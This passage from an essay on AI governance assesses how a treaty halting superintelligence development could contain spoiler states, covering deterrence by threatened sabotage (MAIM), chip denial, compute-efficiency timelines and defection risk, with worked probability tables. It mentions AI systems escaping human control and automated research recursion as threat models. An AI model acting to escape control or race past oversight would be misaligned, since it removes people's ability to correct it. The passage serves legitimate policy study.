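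Their precedents include Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. This is an uncomfortable example, because Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that Iraq had already suspended its weapons programmes by then. Scher and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly made by the United States and Israel. It destroyed perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on to install many more.

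The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an attack that is about to happen, but the danger from a model might be years away. Members could promise one another not to retaliate, as the draft provides, but that promise would not bind a country outside the agreement.

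### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments might threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that no great power would let a rival build a system that might dominate it or escape human control. The threatened state would sabotage the project first, through covert interference and cyberattacks if possible and physical attacks on data centres if necessary. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to race ahead.

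The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something they can verify. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation builds a better one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome, but says they would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it.

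In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side could see enough of the other's progress. He argues that governments that concentrate on chips and data centres may miss better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having used much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A false alarm could be just as dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and attack. Arnold adds that spying could speed up the race, because a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to get there.

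In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would be watching intensely for a danger with no clear threshold. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

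Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also think vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Their point about the race is fair, since a frightened government would consider sabotage whatever theorists wrote. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a government might not know that its rival had begun an intelligence recursion.

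In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work, taking China as the saboteur. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that China would set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are personal judgements, and raising each by ten points would increase the result to 39%, while lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 15%. Even 39% would be too low for anyone relying on such threats to prevent superintelligence.

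Threats of sabotage may also become less effective over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that AI projects could become resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference, leaving only the threat of missiles. That situation would be dangerously unstable.

Proposals conflict on how much governments should harden their AI infrastructure. MAIM's supporters want governments to avoid heavily hardening their data centres and to build them in remote places, so that a rival could disable them without killing many people. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, harden and disperse its AI infrastructure, and to exchange formal promises with China not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict.

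Resilience would make a surprise attack less tempting, but an agreement's members would lose the threat of attack as a means of enforcement. They could perhaps keep some of both benefits by promising never to attack sites open to inspectors and reserving the threat for sites closed to them.

### Actors that discount the cost

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that gives up its AI programme under threat loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the programme. So the threat alone gives it little reason to stop. To see when this objection applies, suppose a forbidden project costs 20 to build and the government values success at either 100 or 1,000. The table shows how likely sabotage must be to deter it, with and without a further penalty of 50, such as sanctions, if the project fails.

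| Value of success | Further penalty | Chance of sabotage needed before building | Chance needed once built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50 | 53% | 67% |
| 1,000 | None | 98% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 93% | 95% |

Threats work much better before a government has spent its money, which is a reason to make them early. Once it has built the data centre, a threat to destroy the project deters it only if destruction is certain or it would also suffer a further penalty. That penalty makes a large difference to a government that values success at 100, but very little to one that values it at 1,000.

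Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race despite the threat, but think the threat would still be useful. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences once it expected a strong response. They may be right about most governments, but probably not about Stedman's total spoilers.

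Prevention can work even when the spoiler doesn't care about the consequences. Sabotage that works 90% of the time will usually stop a fanatic as well as a calculating government. But the fanatic may try again, and three attempts would give it about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. Withholding chips has an advantage over sabotage because it reduces both the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success.

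### When the spoiler has nuclear weapons or runs the agreement

Force is hardest to use against the states most able to defy an agreement. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, the United States drew up plans to bomb the country's reactor at Yongbyon, but officials feared a war that would kill huge numbers of people in South Korea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme among its precedents, but the sabotage did not prevent North Korea from building an arsenal.

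Fighting between nuclear powers can stay limited. India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone attacks for four days in May 2025 and then stopped. Still, a government would be taking an enormous risk if it destroyed a nuclear power's data centre, especially if it was unsure what the data centre was being used for. If the nuclear power has few chips, as North Korea does, containment would have to rely mostly on denying it more.

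The threat of sabotage might come from Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack other countries' AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that it might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting those projects or stealing the best models. A verified halt should reduce Russia's motive to attack, if it believed the verification.

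Containment is weakest when the spoiler is one of the custodians. The United States or China could use its veto on the Executive Council to block a finding that it had broken the agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a training run large enough to need monitoring would also require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either country could therefore hold up the other's permitted research indefinitely without breaking any rule.

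Article XII formally covers a defecting custodian, since any member may act without the Council. China could disable a forbidden American data centre, and the United States would already have promised not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or take reprisals. A president seems very unlikely to keep that promise. The two countries would probably return to threatening each other, as they would under MAIM, though with better information about each other's chips.

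Other members would have some leverage over the United States. American chip designers depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory, so those countries could slow an American breakout. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence and might not dare. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize or destroy the equipment. These safeguards might contain even a founding member, but they would also let each country threaten the others' economies.

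### How long denial could last

How long denial can delay a spoiler depends largely on how fast research reduces the need for chips. Scher and colleagues use the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. In a rough analysis in December 2025, Aaron Scher suggested that the yearly reduction might be as high as 60-fold for matching abilities others have already reached.

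Suppose a spoiler has one hundredth of the compute it would need today to build a forbidden system. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of gᵗ over t years. The spoiler has enough compute when gᵗ = 100, which takes ln(100)/ln(g) years.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' rate, with the spoiler also doubling its compute every year | 2.6 |
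| 16-fold | Assumed, as a middle case | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | Aaron Scher's rough estimate | 1.1 |

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so these figures show how quickly denial weakens, but not when it would fail. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute alone. Another discovery of that size would cut the spoiler's wait at the threefold rate from 4.2 years to 2.4.

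An agreement that limited research would slow these efficiency gains. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, the spoiler would need about 11 years. If a fifth of its chips also wore out every year and it could not replace them, it would need 25 years. This is the strongest practical case for the draft's intrusive limits on research, since controls on hardware alone might last only a few years. The spoiler's own researchers would not obey those limits, but the MIRI team thinks that a rogue state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

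A spoiler could start by downloading an existing model and trying to improve it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with publicly available weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. If that was still true when an agreement took effect, the downloaded model could be close to the frontier. To limit this, the draft prohibits further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new models, according to MIRI.

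If the spoiler did get enough chips, it would still need a data centre to run them in. Finke puts the time to build a frontier data centre at about four months, and a less experienced builder might take a year. That would leave time for inspection, negotiation or sabotage, but probably not for sanctions to change a determined government's mind. If the chips were already in working data centres, the members might have only days or weeks to respond.

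There could be even less time to contain a spoiler if AI systems were able to do the research themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja cite David Abecassis of MIRI, who argues that the jump to superintelligence might then take days to weeks, too fast for rivals to respond, but they reply that most projections put it at months to years. Inspectors and diplomats could do very little if they had only days to act, but months would be long enough to be useful.

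The members could gain more time by dismantling the hardware. Scher and colleagues say that without existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against this because they think monitoring would be good enough, and because people would lose the use of today's AI systems. If monitoring turned out to be unreliable, the case for keeping the chips would be much weaker.

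### How much defection an agreement can bear

Peace between the signatories of a civil war settlement can survive even though an excluded group keeps fighting, as in Nilsson's cases. Such a group can kill many people without gaining control of the country, but an outsider that built superintelligence might affect everyone at once.

Suppose five actors outside an AI agreement each have an independent 2% chance a year of building superintelligence. The chance that all five fail for ten years is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. That chance rises to 95% over thirty years. To keep the ten-year risk at 10%, the members would have to reduce each actor's yearly chance to about 0.2%.

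The 2% figure is invented, and the actors might not be independent. If all five depended on the same discovery, so that they succeeded or failed together, the ten-year risk would be only 18%. The risk would also be 18% if four of the five joined the agreement and kept to it, so bringing in potential spoilers could reduce the risk as much as a large improvement in containment.

The MIRI team believes containment must be nearly complete because a single superintelligence could kill everyone. It hopes for at least as much adherence as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has achieved. But India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after that treaty took effect in 1970. By the MIRI team's standard, an agreement with the same record would have failed when the first of these countries succeeded.

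An agreement that doesn't stop every developer may still be better than none, because it delays the danger and gives researchers more time to make AI safe. But the team points out that partial adoption slows down the most careful developers while reckless ones continue. Suppose that without an agreement there is a 95% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 48%. If a partial agreement cuts the chance that somebody builds it to 64%, but leaves only reckless developers, who have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe if they succeed, the overall risk rises to about 51%. If better containment cut the chance that they succeed to 10%, the overall risk would fall to 8%.

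Mazarr would tolerate much more, because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, none of which would give a country absolute control. The same five actors would achieve about one success per decade on average (5 × 10 × 0.02). If each success caused serious harm that societies could recover from, an agreement might still be worth keeping, just as governments keep laws against crimes they cannot eliminate. But someone who expects gradual harm may also see no need for limits as strict as those in the Scher draft.

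The disagreement is largely about whether automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one before others could respond. If so, a small hidden project might be decisive; otherwise, the members would have time to find it and catch up.

Members also have to agree on how serious a particular leak is. The MIRI team warns that governments may abandon the limits and join the race unless they are certain they can stop a forbidden project. A harmless violation could therefore end an agreement if nobody could tell how large it was. Members could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how to respond to violations of different sizes. A run slightly above the ceiling on a thousand smuggled chips might lead to seizures and prosecutions. An undeclared data centre with a hundred thousand chips would call for an immediate inspection and, if the government refused, for the measures in Article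 XII.
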